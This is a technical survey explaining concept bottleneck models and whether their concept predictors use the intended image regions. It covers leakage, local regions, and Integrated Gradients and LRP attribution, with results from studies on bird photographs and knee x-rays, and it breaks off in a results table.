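# Do concept bottleneck models predict concepts from the intended input features?

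## Concept bottleneck models and the features they are meant to use

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that makes its prediction in two steps. It first predicts a set of concepts that people have named in advance, such as "black wing" or "bone spur". It then predicts a label, such as the species of a bird or the severity of arthritis in a knee, from those concept values alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present form, reviving an idea that researchers had tried in 2009 on faces and animals. Its appeal is that a person can inspect the concepts behind a prediction. An ordinary image classifier outputs only a label such as "crow", whereas a CBM also outputs the wing colour and beak shape that led to that label. Interest has grown quickly, and about half of the more than 100 papers surveyed in *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab,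 Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) date from 2025.

The middle step helps a reader only if the model predicts each concept from the part of the input that the concept's name suggests. The design doesn't guarantee this, and since 2021 several groups have tested whether it happens.

### Two predictors and three ways to train them

Let $x$ be the input, $c$ the vector of its $k$ true concept values, and $y$ its label. The concept predictor $g$ maps $x$ to predicted concept values $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and the label predictor $f$ maps those to a predicted label, so the whole model is $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. Some papers call $g$ the concept encoder and $f$ the task predictor. For bird photographs, Koh and colleagues used a large convolutional network (Inception-v3) as $g$ and a single linear layer as $f$. Almost all the complexity of such a model is therefore in the step from pixels to concepts, which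 a reader cannot inspect.

Training needs examples that carry both concept labels and a final label. Write $L_{C_j}$ for a loss that measures how far the $j$-th predicted concept is from its true value, and $L_Y$ for the corresponding loss on the label. In *independent* training, the two predictors never meet until training is over:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)});\, c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)});\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

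Here $f$ learns from true concepts, although at test time it receives predicted ones. *Sequential* training keeps the same $\hat{g}$ but fits $f$ to the concept values that $\hat{g}$ actually produces:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)}));\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

*Joint* training fits both at once, with a weight $\lambda > 0$ on the concept losses:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)}));\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)});\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

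As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier that is not trained to match the concepts. Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.01$ for birds and $\lambda = 1$ for knee x-rays.

The independent, sequential and joint models misidentified the species in 24.0%, 24.3% and 19.9% of test bird photographs, compared with 17.5% for a standard network of the same shape. Their concept predictions were wrong only 3.1% to 3.4% of the time. This low error rate makes the predictions look somewhat better than they are, because on average only about one bird concept in ten is present, so a predictor that always answered "absent" would be right about 90% of the time. But the average F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, was 0.92, so the concept predictions are also good by a stricter standard.

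### Intervening on a concept

Intervening on a concept means overwriting its predicted value by hand and letting $f$ recompute the label. If the model mistakes a bright artefact for a bone spur, a radiologist who notices the error can set "bone spur" to absent and read off the new severity grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by substituting true concept values for predicted ones. On knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the root mean square error of the grade (on a scale from 0 to 3) from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

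Corrections of this kind are often the main evidence that a CBM uses its concepts properly, but they can test only $f$, not $g$. The corrected value replaces $g$'s output, so the label may improve in the same way whether $g$ used the bone, the edge of the film or anything else.

### Bird photographs and their concept labels

The bird photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 pictures of 200 species. Crowdworkers who were not birders labelled each picture for 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, with only one worker providing each label. The labels are noisy. For example, one worker would label a species' belly red and another would label it rufous (reddish-brown).

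Koh and colleagues cleaned up the bird labels by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow pictures were marked "black wing", they gave that label to every crow picture. They then dropped every attribute present in fewer than ten species, which left 112 concepts. The resulting labels are *class-level*, meaning that all pictures of a species share the same concept values. Their knee x-rays have *instance-level* labels because radiologists assessed each image, so two knees with the same severity grade can differ in their concepts.

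The vote removes noise but introduces other errors. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that it goes wrong where a part is hidden and where birds of one species differ by sex or age. Male and female mallards, the standard example, look quite different but share one concept vector, as Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*. Cropped pictures cause the same problem. CUB records which parts are visible in each picture, but Koh and colleagues used that record only to make their interventions realistic, not for training. So $g$ may receive the target "black tail: present" for a photograph with no tail in it, and it can fit that target only by using something other than the tail.

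Class-level labels also tie the concepts to one another, because the species determines all 112 values. The training set therefore contains at most 200 different concept vectors, and any feature that identifies the species, anywhere on the bird or in the background, predicts all 112 concepts.

### Accurate concepts from the wrong pixels

The *intended features* of a concept are the parts of an input that a person would use to decide whether the concept is present. The question is whether $g_j(x)$, the predicted value of concept $j$, depends only on that concept's intended features. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) examined this question on CUB. They expected the wing concept to correspond to the wing, but their saliency maps for it spread over the entire bird.

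High concept accuracy does not show that a model predicts concepts from the intended input features. Every term in the training losses above compares an output with a label, and none refers to a location in the image. Koh and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that a skewed validation set can let a model score well on concepts through spurious correlations. This is easiest to see in a dataset simple enough to write out in full.

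Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, built a set of images that each show three playing cards. The concepts are the individual cards, and the label is the poker hand. In one version, each of the six hands always consists of the same three cards. The straight flush is the Two, Three and Four of Hearts. The Three also appears in the straight, but the Two and Four appear in no other hand. On these images, a predictor for the concept "Two of Hearts" can therefore be as accurate using only the pixels of the Four as using only the pixels of the Two.

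| Image | True value of "Two of Hearts" | Output of the predictor that uses the Two | Output of the predictor that uses the Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight flush (Two and Four both visible) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any of the other five hands (neither visible) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A new hand with the Two but not the Four | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows cover the whole dataset. The two predictors give the same output on every image in it, so they have the same concept loss. They also have the same label loss, because $f$ receives the same values from both. This is true for any choice of $\lambda$. More pictures of the same six hands would not distinguish the predictors, and both would score 100% on a held-out test set of such pictures. A third predictor that averages over the two cards does equally well. The architecture, the starting weights or which card is easier to detect may determine which predictor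 the model learns, but the labels do not. Only an image like the one in the last row could distinguish them, and the dataset has none.

Birds are a less extreme case, because black wings and black tails sometimes occur apart. But their correlation can similarly lead a model to predict one from the other. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2024) proves that when concepts are strongly correlated, there exists a predictor that achieves low error on one concept using only information about others.

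Users can be misled if they assume that a model predicts a concept from the same features they would use. Furby and colleagues describe a radiologist using a model that predicts "fracture" and "edema" from chest x-rays. She sees "fracture: present" and assumes that the model based this on the bone, as she would. Suppose that the model instead relies on a fixation plate, which patients with treated fractures tend to have. The prediction will be right for most of these patients. For a patient with a fresh break and no plate, the model may well output "fracture: absent", and the radiologist may take this as a second opinion on the bone, even though the model did not use the bone. If she noticed the break herself, she could correct the concept value, but this would fix the prediction only for that patient and leave $g$ unchanged.

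### The local region of a concept

To test a predictor, researchers need to fix which features count as intended. Raman and colleagues do this with the *local region*. Suppose an image $x$ has $m$ features, say its pixels. The local region of concept $j$ in that image, written

$$\mathcal{L}_j(x) \subseteq \{1, \dots, m\},$$

is a smallest set of features that suffices to decide the concept completely. For "wing colour" it is the pixels of the wing. The region depends on the image as well as on the concept, since the wing is in a different place in each photograph. Raman and colleagues hold that a concept predictor should not react to changes outside this region. In symbols, $g_j(x') = g_j(x)$ for every image $x'$ that agrees with $x$ on $\mathcal{L}_j(x)$.

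The definition picks out the right region only if "suffices" refers to images in general, including hands that the dataset lacks. Among the six poker hands alone, the pixels of the Four of Hearts suffice to decide whether the Two is present, so the wrong card would be as good a local region as the right one. Raman and colleagues evidently intend the general reading, since they say that features outside the region have no bearing on whether the concept is truly present. A smallest set also need not be unique. If both wings are visible, either one may be enough to determine the wing colour.

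Some concepts concern the whole image, so their local region is all of $\{1, \dots, m\}$. Every predictor of such a concept passes the test because nothing lies outside the region, and Raman and colleagues therefore set these concepts aside. Bird size is an intermediate case. A person needs to see at least the bird's whole outline to judge that it is medium-sized, so it is acceptable for a predictor of "medium-sized" to depend on the entire bird, but not for a predictor of "leg colour" to do so.

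### Wrong region, leakage and plain inaccuracy

Use of features outside the local region is easy to confuse with *concept leakage*, in which predicted concept values carry information beyond the concept itself. Leakage is possible because a true concept value is 0 or 1, while a predicted one can be anything in between. A reader would take outputs of 0.90 and 0.99 both to mean "present", but $f$ can treat them differently, and joint training encourages $g$ to encode extra information in such differences. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, showed this on synthetic data with two concepts and a label that is positive if either concept is present. With a low weight on the concept losses ($\lambda = 0.01$), the predicted values for the first concept followed the label more closely than they followed the concept.

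The formal definition uses mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Write $C_i$ for the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ for its predicted value and $Y$ for the label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes leakage about the label from leakage about another concept $j$:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

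Neither inequality includes the input, so a model can use the wrong pixels without any leakage. For example, the predictor that detects the Two of Hearts from the Four outputs the true concept value on every image in the dataset, so its accuracy is perfect and both inequalities become equalities. A model can also leak while using the right pixels. A predictor of "black wing" might depend on the wing alone but output 0.99 for glossy black and 0.90 for dull black. If gloss differs between species, $f$ can use the difference in outputs, which is leakage. The predictor is still accurate, which fits the observation in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) that even accurate concepts can leak. Poor accuracy is a separate fault, since a predictor may depend only on the wing and still mistake dark brown for black.

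Parisini and colleagues note that leakage is impossible by definition in a model with independent training whose concept values are rounded to 0 or 1 before they reach $f$. However, rounding these values does not change which pixels the model uses to predict each concept. Independent and sequential training produce the same $\hat{g}$, by the formulas above, so if a model predicts a wing concept from the tail, switching between the two methods cannot make it use the wing instead.

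Papers on leakage do not always distinguish it from the use of unintended input features. Espinosa Zarlenga, for instance, lists the whole-bird maps of Margeloiu and colleagues among the early evidence for leakage. He argues that some leakage is benign because a concept set often lacks something that the label requires. Without "scales", for example, a model will struggle to recognise reptiles, and the leaked information keeps it accurate. Even if he is right, this does not justify predicting "black wing" from the tail, because a reader who sees the concept will still be wrong about what the model detected.

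### Attribution methods and saliency maps

The earliest tests of concept predictors relied on *attribution methods*, which score how much each input feature contributed to one output of a trained network on one input. A positive score means that the feature raised the output, and a negative score means that it lowered it. Laid over the image as colours, often red for positive and blue for negative, the scores form a *saliency map*. In a CBM the output can be a single concept, so the map for "black wing" should highlight the wing. Researchers can also apply the method to $f$ to see which concepts contributed to the species prediction. Each map describes one model on one image, so a claim about a model in general needs many maps. Attribution methods also calculate scores differently, so two methods can produce different maps for the same prediction. A more direct test is to change the image,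 for example by covering the wing with a constant colour, and see whether the predicted value of "black wing" changes.

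## Integrated Gradients on bird photographs: the 2021 study

In 2021 Margeloiu and colleagues trained CBMs on bird photographs and computed saliency maps for individual concepts. They mainly used Integrated Gradients (IG), because practitioners often use it and it had done well in an earlier comparison of attribution methods. They also used two simpler methods, plain gradients and SmoothGrad.

### How Integrated Gradients works

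IG comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Let $F$ be the output to explain, which in a CBM can be one predicted concept value $g_j(x)$. Besides the image $x$, the method needs a *baseline* $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal. For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a completely black picture. IG follows the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, along which the black picture gradually brightens into the photograph, and adds up how strongly $F$ responds to each pixel on the way:

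$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The partial derivative is the rate at which $F$ changes when pixel $i$ alone changes slightly. The integral averages this rate over the path, and the factor in front is the total change in pixel $i$ along the path. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value.

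The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, a property called *completeness*:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This follows from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ grows, $F$ changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \partial F / \partial x_i$, and integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change. If the predicted value of "black wing" is 0.95 for a photograph and 0.05 for the baseline, the pixel scores add up to 0.90.

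Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs, so a curved path from baseline to image would also satisfy it and could give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives two inputs equal scores when they have equal values and swapping them never changes the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that proofs of this kind fix the class of methods in advance, so IG still depends on assumptions.

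If $F$ does not depend on a pixel, the IG score of that pixel is zero, so a non-zero score on the tail implies that the output depends on the tail somewhere along the path. But a pixel can also score zero when the output depends on it. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is $(0, 0)$ and the input is $(1, 3)$. IG gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the whole path. However, setting $x_2$ to zero would cut the output from 1 to 0. A bird's legs can therefore be blank on a map even though the prediction depends on them.

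### Plain gradients and SmoothGrad

A plain gradient map uses only the partial derivatives at the image itself, with no baseline or path. It measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount, not how much each pixel contributed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments whose total value after ten years is $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds \$1.05 to the final sum if put into the first investment and \$10 if put into the second. But if someone put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first contributes \$105,000 and the second \$10,000. With a baseline of zero, IG gives these contributions.

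Gradients also vanish where the output has levelled off, which is called *saturation*. If a network already gives "black wing" a probability near 1, lightening the wing slightly may barely change the output, even if the network uses only the wing. IG largely avoids this problem because its path starts at the baseline, before the output has levelled off.

Plain gradient maps are also noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the picture. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that much of this noise comes from sharp, meaningless fluctuations in the derivative. They showed that the gradient for a single pixel can change considerably between two images that look identical to a person. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting maps:

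$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

A noise level of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 samples made little difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged clarity by eye, since nobody knows what the correct map for a trained network looks like. A clearer map may not represent the network more accurately.

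### Two parts that each suffice

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a very small network to show how saturation affects attribution. It has two inputs:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

The output equals $x_1 + x_2$ until the sum reaches 1 and then stays at 1. On the straight line from the baseline $(0, 0)$ to the input $(1, 1)$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal $\alpha$, so the output is $2\alpha$ up to $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1 after that. The partial derivative for each variable is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, which averages to 0.5. Each variable changes by 1, so IG gives each a score of 0.5. The scores add up to $F(1,1) - F(0,0) = 1$, as completeness requires.

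| Measure at the input (1, 1) | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.2$ | about 0.0002 | about 0.0002 |
| Fall in output when this input alone becomes 0 | 0 | 0 |

SmoothGrad hardly improves on the plain gradient here because noise of that size almost never pushes the sum below 1. Deleting either input alone has no effect because the other keeps the output at 1, but deleting both cuts the output to 0.

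Let $x_1$ be the blackness of a bird's wing, $x_2$ the blackness of its tail, and $F$ the predicted value of "black wing". A predictor like this is quite plausible on CUB, where the two concepts often occur together. For a bird with a black wing and a black tail, the IG map colours both parts equally and the plain gradient map is blank. Covering only the tail doesn't change the prediction, so a researcher may conclude that the model relies on the wing. But covering only the wing doesn't change it either, which would suggest by the same reasoning that the model relies on the tail.

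Ancona and colleagues describe this kind of disagreement with a property they call *Sensitivity-n*. A method satisfies it if, for every set of $n$ features, the features' scores add up to the change in output when all $n$ are removed. In the example, IG satisfies this for $n = 2$, where both the sum and the change are 1, but not for $n = 1$, where the score is 0.5 and the change is 0. They prove that none of the methods they studied, including IG, can satisfy it for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, because a single number per pixel cannot record how pixels act together.

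Raman and colleagues say that changes outside the local region should not affect a concept predictor's output. In the example, the predictor meets this condition for the bird with a black wing and a black tail, because $F(1, x_2) = 1$ whatever $x_2$ is, even though IG assigns half of the output to the tail. It breaks the condition for a bird with a pale wing, where $F(0, 0) = 0$ but $F(0, 1) = 1$, so a black tail alone is enough for the output "black wing: present". An IG map that spreads over several parts can therefore reveal a dependence that covering one part at a time would miss, but it cannot show whether changing one of those parts would change the prediction for this bird.

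### The baseline for a black wing

A black baseline can make IG miss the relevant pixels for a concept such as "black wing". Where the wing is fully black, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, so the IG score is zero even if the predictor uses only those pixels. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) demonstrates the problem on an image classifier that recognises a killer whale, where the map leaves out the black parts of the animal. A baseline of any other uniform colour would hide the parts of that colour instead.

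Margeloiu and colleagues used a baseline of Gaussian noise, in which each pixel has a random value. A few pixels will still match the photograph by chance and receive scores near zero, but averaging the scores over several random baselines fixes most of these. According to *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020), a noise image is no more natural than a black one, because a network trained on photographs has seen neither.

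"Gaussian noise" can also mean two different baselines. If the baseline is pure noise, it contains no bird, and the IG scores divide up the change in output that the bird causes. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses the term for a baseline made by adding noise to the photograph. If that noise is weak, the bird remains visible and the model may still predict "black wing". By completeness, the scores then sum to nearly zero, and the map mostly shows the effect of removing the noise. Margeloiu and colleagues do not report which kind they used, how strong the noise was or how many baselines they averaged, so their IG maps are hard to interpret precisely. Their two other methods avoid this problem because they need no baseline.

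### Maps for wings, legs and bills

The bird models used the same 112 class-level concepts as Koh and colleagues' models, and the joint model used the same concept weight, $\lambda = 0.01$. Margeloiu and colleagues compared the maps of a joint model with those of an independent one. Separate maps for a sequential model are unnecessary because its concept predictor is the same as in independent training.

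The model treats each value of an attribute as a separate yes-or-no concept, so "wing pattern" has one map for "solid", one for "spotted" and one for "striped". To get a single map for the whole attribute, Margeloiu and colleagues either averaged these maps equally or gave more weight to the values with higher predicted scores.

If the maps keep their signs, their plain mean may understate the wing's contribution. IG is linear, so the mean of the three maps is the map of the mean of the three outputs. Suppose a patch of wing raises the output for "striped" by 0.3 and lowers the output for "solid" by 0.3. These scores cancel, and the patch disappears from the average although it helped to decide the pattern. For "wing pattern", Margeloiu and colleagues also show a separate map for each value, which avoids this cancellation.

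They report much the same result for every attribute they show:

- For "wing pattern", the IG maps covered the entire bird in both the joint and the independent model.
- For "leg color", none of the three methods highlighted the leg in either model.
- For "bill shape", and in further maps for "wing pattern", the scores were concentrated outside the named part in both models.

The independent model is more informative than the other because its concept predictor never receives the species label during training. An incentive to pass on extra information about the species therefore cannot explain why its maps spread. The class-level concept labels could explain it, since anything that identifies the species also predicts those labels.

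The finding for wings is better supported than the one for legs. High IG scores outside the wing imply that the output depends on those pixels somewhere between the baseline and the image. A leg that is blank in the map is much weaker evidence, because saturation can hide the leg's influence in a gradient map and another body part can mask it in an IG map, as in the example with $\min(x_1, x_2)$. The maps for "leg color" are good evidence that the models use something besides the leg, but not that they ignore the leg.

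Even for wings, the maps do not show how much of the prediction comes from the wrong place. Almost every pixel has some influence on a deep network's output, so some colour outside the wing is expected. A predictor with 80% of its total score on the wing and one with 20% could both produce a map that covers the bird. Margeloiu and colleagues do not report a localisation measure that would distinguish these cases, such as the share of the score inside the wing. Furby and colleagues later measured the distance between the brightest point and the named part, for both IG and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation.

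The result is also limited because all the maps come from training images on which both models predicted the shown concepts correctly. Using correct predictions makes sense, because a map of a mistake could look odd for other reasons. But a network can fit its training images through details that don't help on new ones, so the maps might look different on images it has not seen.

Margeloiu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "none of the concepts" map to anything semantically meaningful in the input, a broad claim based on example maps for three bird attributes. They mention in an appendix that the same technique could check whether a concept about the tibia, the shin bone, corresponds to the tibia in a knee x-ray, but they show no x-ray maps. These would have been a useful comparison because the knee concepts have instance-level labels. If the knee maps were well localised, the bird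 concepts' class-level labels would be the likely cause of their diffuse maps.

They also question their own method, writing that existing saliency methods may be "ill-equipped to study attribution for concept bottlenecks", but they do not say why. Ancona and colleagues' comparison of attribution methods suggests one possible reason. They found that on Inception-v3, the kind of network that Koh and colleagues used for birds, every gradient-based method they tested, including IG, predicted poorly whether removing pixels would raise or lower the output. They link this to the visible noise in the maps. Some of the scatter in a bird map may therefore come from the attribution method rather than the concept predictor.

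### One concept in the bottleneck

In their second experiment, Margeloiu and colleagues tested what information the concept values contain. They reduced the bottleneck to a single concept and trained models to predict the severity of arthritis in a knee x-ray, repeating this for each of the ten available concepts. They compared these models with a *concept oracle*, which predicts severity from the concept's true value using the independent model's label predictor. If a CBM passes on only the concept, it should not do much better than the oracle.

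| Model | Error with one concept (lowest to highest of the ten) | Error with all ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The errors are root mean square errors of the grade, averaged over five training runs, with standard deviations below 0.01. The joint model beats the oracle on every concept. The gap is widest for the tenth, where the oracle's error is 0.80 and the joint model's is 0.44, nearly as low as with all ten concepts. The joint model's single value must therefore contain much information about the grade that the true concept value does not, which is called leakage. Sequential and independent models stay close to the oracle but do slightly better on some concepts (0.56 and 0.58 against 0.62 for the first concept), probably because predicted values,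 unlike true ones, can fall between the steps of a concept's scale.

Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the joint model's advantage depends on $\lambda$. They kept $\lambda$ at 1, the value Koh and colleagues had chosen for ten concepts. If the concept losses are summed, as in the formula of Koh and colleagues, reducing ten concepts to one removes nine of the ten concept-loss terms. The label loss then has relatively more influence than in an ordinary joint model, so the experiment probably overstates how much an ordinary joint model leaks.

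Margeloiu and colleagues also applied IG to the label predictors of the bird models, to see which concepts mattered for each species. They measured the agreement between two models' scores by $R^2$, which is 1 when one set of scores fully predicts the other in a linear fit. It was 0.47 between the oracle and the sequential model, 0.24 between the oracle and the joint model, and 0.07 between the sequential and joint models. They take this as a sign that the predicted concepts serve as proxies for the label. The low agreement may have a simpler cause, though, because bird concepts are so strongly correlated that label predictors with very different weights can give the same answers.

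Like other measures of leakage, these numbers do not show where in an x-ray or photograph the information came from. The joint model might use only the part of the knee that the concept describes, or it might use the whole knee. It probably uses the whole knee for the tenth concept, because that concept's true value contains so little information about the grade. But the error would be 0.44 either way, and only a test that involves the pixels could determine which part of the image the model uses.

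The independent model leaked little in one experiment, so Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only way to obtain a CBM whose labels really depend on its concepts. But in the other experiment, on the bird photographs, the independent model's maps were as diffuse as the joint model's.

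## Layer-wise Relevance Propagation on bird photographs: the 2023 study

Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods were poorly suited to CBMs, so their diffuse maps could have come from either the concept predictors or the saliency method. In 2023, Furby and colleagues repeated the test with another attribution method, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). They also measured the distance from the strongest point of each map to the bird part named in the concept.

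### How LRP divides up an output

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP as a way to split one output of a network into a score for each pixel. The method starts with the output value, which it treats as the *relevance* of the output neuron. It divides this relevance among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each of their shares among the neurons of the next layer down, and so on until it reaches the pixels. The total should stay the same at every layer, a property called *conservation*:

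$$F(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p^{(1)}$$

Here $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, and layer 1 consists of the pixels. Conservation resembles the completeness property of Integrated Gradients (IG), but LRP's pixel scores add up to the output itself rather than to the difference between two outputs, so LRP needs no baseline image.

Scores can be positive or negative, as in other attribution methods. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues give the example of a classifier for urban scenes, where buildings and cars should receive positive scores and trees negative ones.

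Bach and colleagues show with a counterexample that conservation alone does not guarantee sensible scores. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to an output of 2. Dividing the 2 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5. These sum to 2, but the input that lowered the output now has a positive score. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, and the user has to choose among those rules.

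### The LRP-0, epsilon and alpha-beta rules

Let $x_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to neuron $j$ in the layer above. Neuron $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, and the total input of neuron $j$ is $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$, where $b_j$ is a constant called the bias. The basic rule, LRP-0, gives each lower neuron a share of the relevance in proportion to its contribution:

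$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

A neuron usually feeds into several neurons above it, and its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them, $R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$.

LRP-0 becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions are 1, 2 and −2.99, then $z_j = 0.01$, and a relevance of 2 splits into 200, 400 and −598. The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$:

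$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the same shares shrink to about 3.9, 7.8 and −11.7, but they sum to only 0.04 because the added term absorbs the rest of the relevance.

The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

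The superscripts mark the positive and negative parts, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are their sums. Because this rule sums the two parts separately, they can't cancel each other in the denominators, so the rule doesn't need an extra term that absorbs relevance. The user chooses how much weight the negative contributions get.

A single neuron shows how much the choice of rule matters. In this example, the neuron has inputs $(1, 2, 1)$, weights $(1, 1, -1)$, relevance 2 and no bias. Its inputs contribute 1, 2 and −1, so $z_j = 2$.

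| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Epsilon, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Alpha-beta, with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ | 1.33 | 2.67 | −2 | 2 |

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the rule ignores negative evidence, so the third input scores 0 even though it lowered the neuron's value. In a predictor for "solid wing", a spot on the wing may be such an input. If every layer used this rule, the spot would be blank on the map, as if the predictor had not used it.

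### What LRP shares with gradients

LRP-0 is closely related to the plain gradient. Many image networks consist of neurons that output $\max(0, z_j)$. Suppose that none of them has a bias and that the relevance of each active neuron $j$ equals its activation $x_j$ times its gradient $\partial F / \partial x_j$, which is true of the output neuron. Since $x_j = z_j$ for an active neuron, LRP-0 gives

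$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, x_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j} = x_i \sum_j w_{ij} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j} = x_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

The same relation therefore holds at the layer below and, by repeating the argument, at the pixels. Each pixel's score is its value times its gradient, so noise in the gradients carries over to the map, and a pixel with the value 0 always scores 0. IG with a black baseline similarly gives black pixels a score of 0, but here the colour that scores 0 depends on how the program scaled the pixels.

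Samek and colleagues argue that LRP overcomes the noise of gradient methods and is fast because it needs only one backward pass. They acknowledge that it depends on the network's structure and requires a carefully designed backward pass. The epsilon and alpha-beta rules are part of that design. In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019) discuss how to choose a rule for each layer. A TU Berlin tutorial (2019) that accompanies their overview applies LRP to VGG-16, the network that Furby and colleagues used.

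Saturation can still cause LRP to miss features. In the small network $F = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ from Shrikumar and colleagues, the inner neuron outputs 0 at the input $(1, 1)$, and the constant 1 supplies the entire output. All three rules then leave the relevance with the constant, so both inputs score 0, although IG gives each of them 0.5. Bach and colleagues point out that biases can absorb relevance and that a user can redistribute it over the inputs if necessary. Like a blank leg on a gradient map, a blank wing on an LRP map is therefore weak evidence that a predictor ignores that part.

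### Four models and a mixture of rules

Furby and colleagues used the same bird photographs and 112 class-level concepts as Koh and colleagues. Their concept predictor $g$ was VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers, already trained on ordinary photographs. The label predictor $f$ was a single linear layer. They trained each of four models three times and kept the best run.

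Two of the models pass the outputs of $g$ through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, before they reach $f$. In the other two, $f$ receives the raw outputs, which are negative for absent concepts and can be larger than 1 for present ones.

| Model | Sigmoid between $g$ and $f$ | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | yes | 96.85% | 77.51% |
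| Sequential | no | 96.85% | 75.35% |
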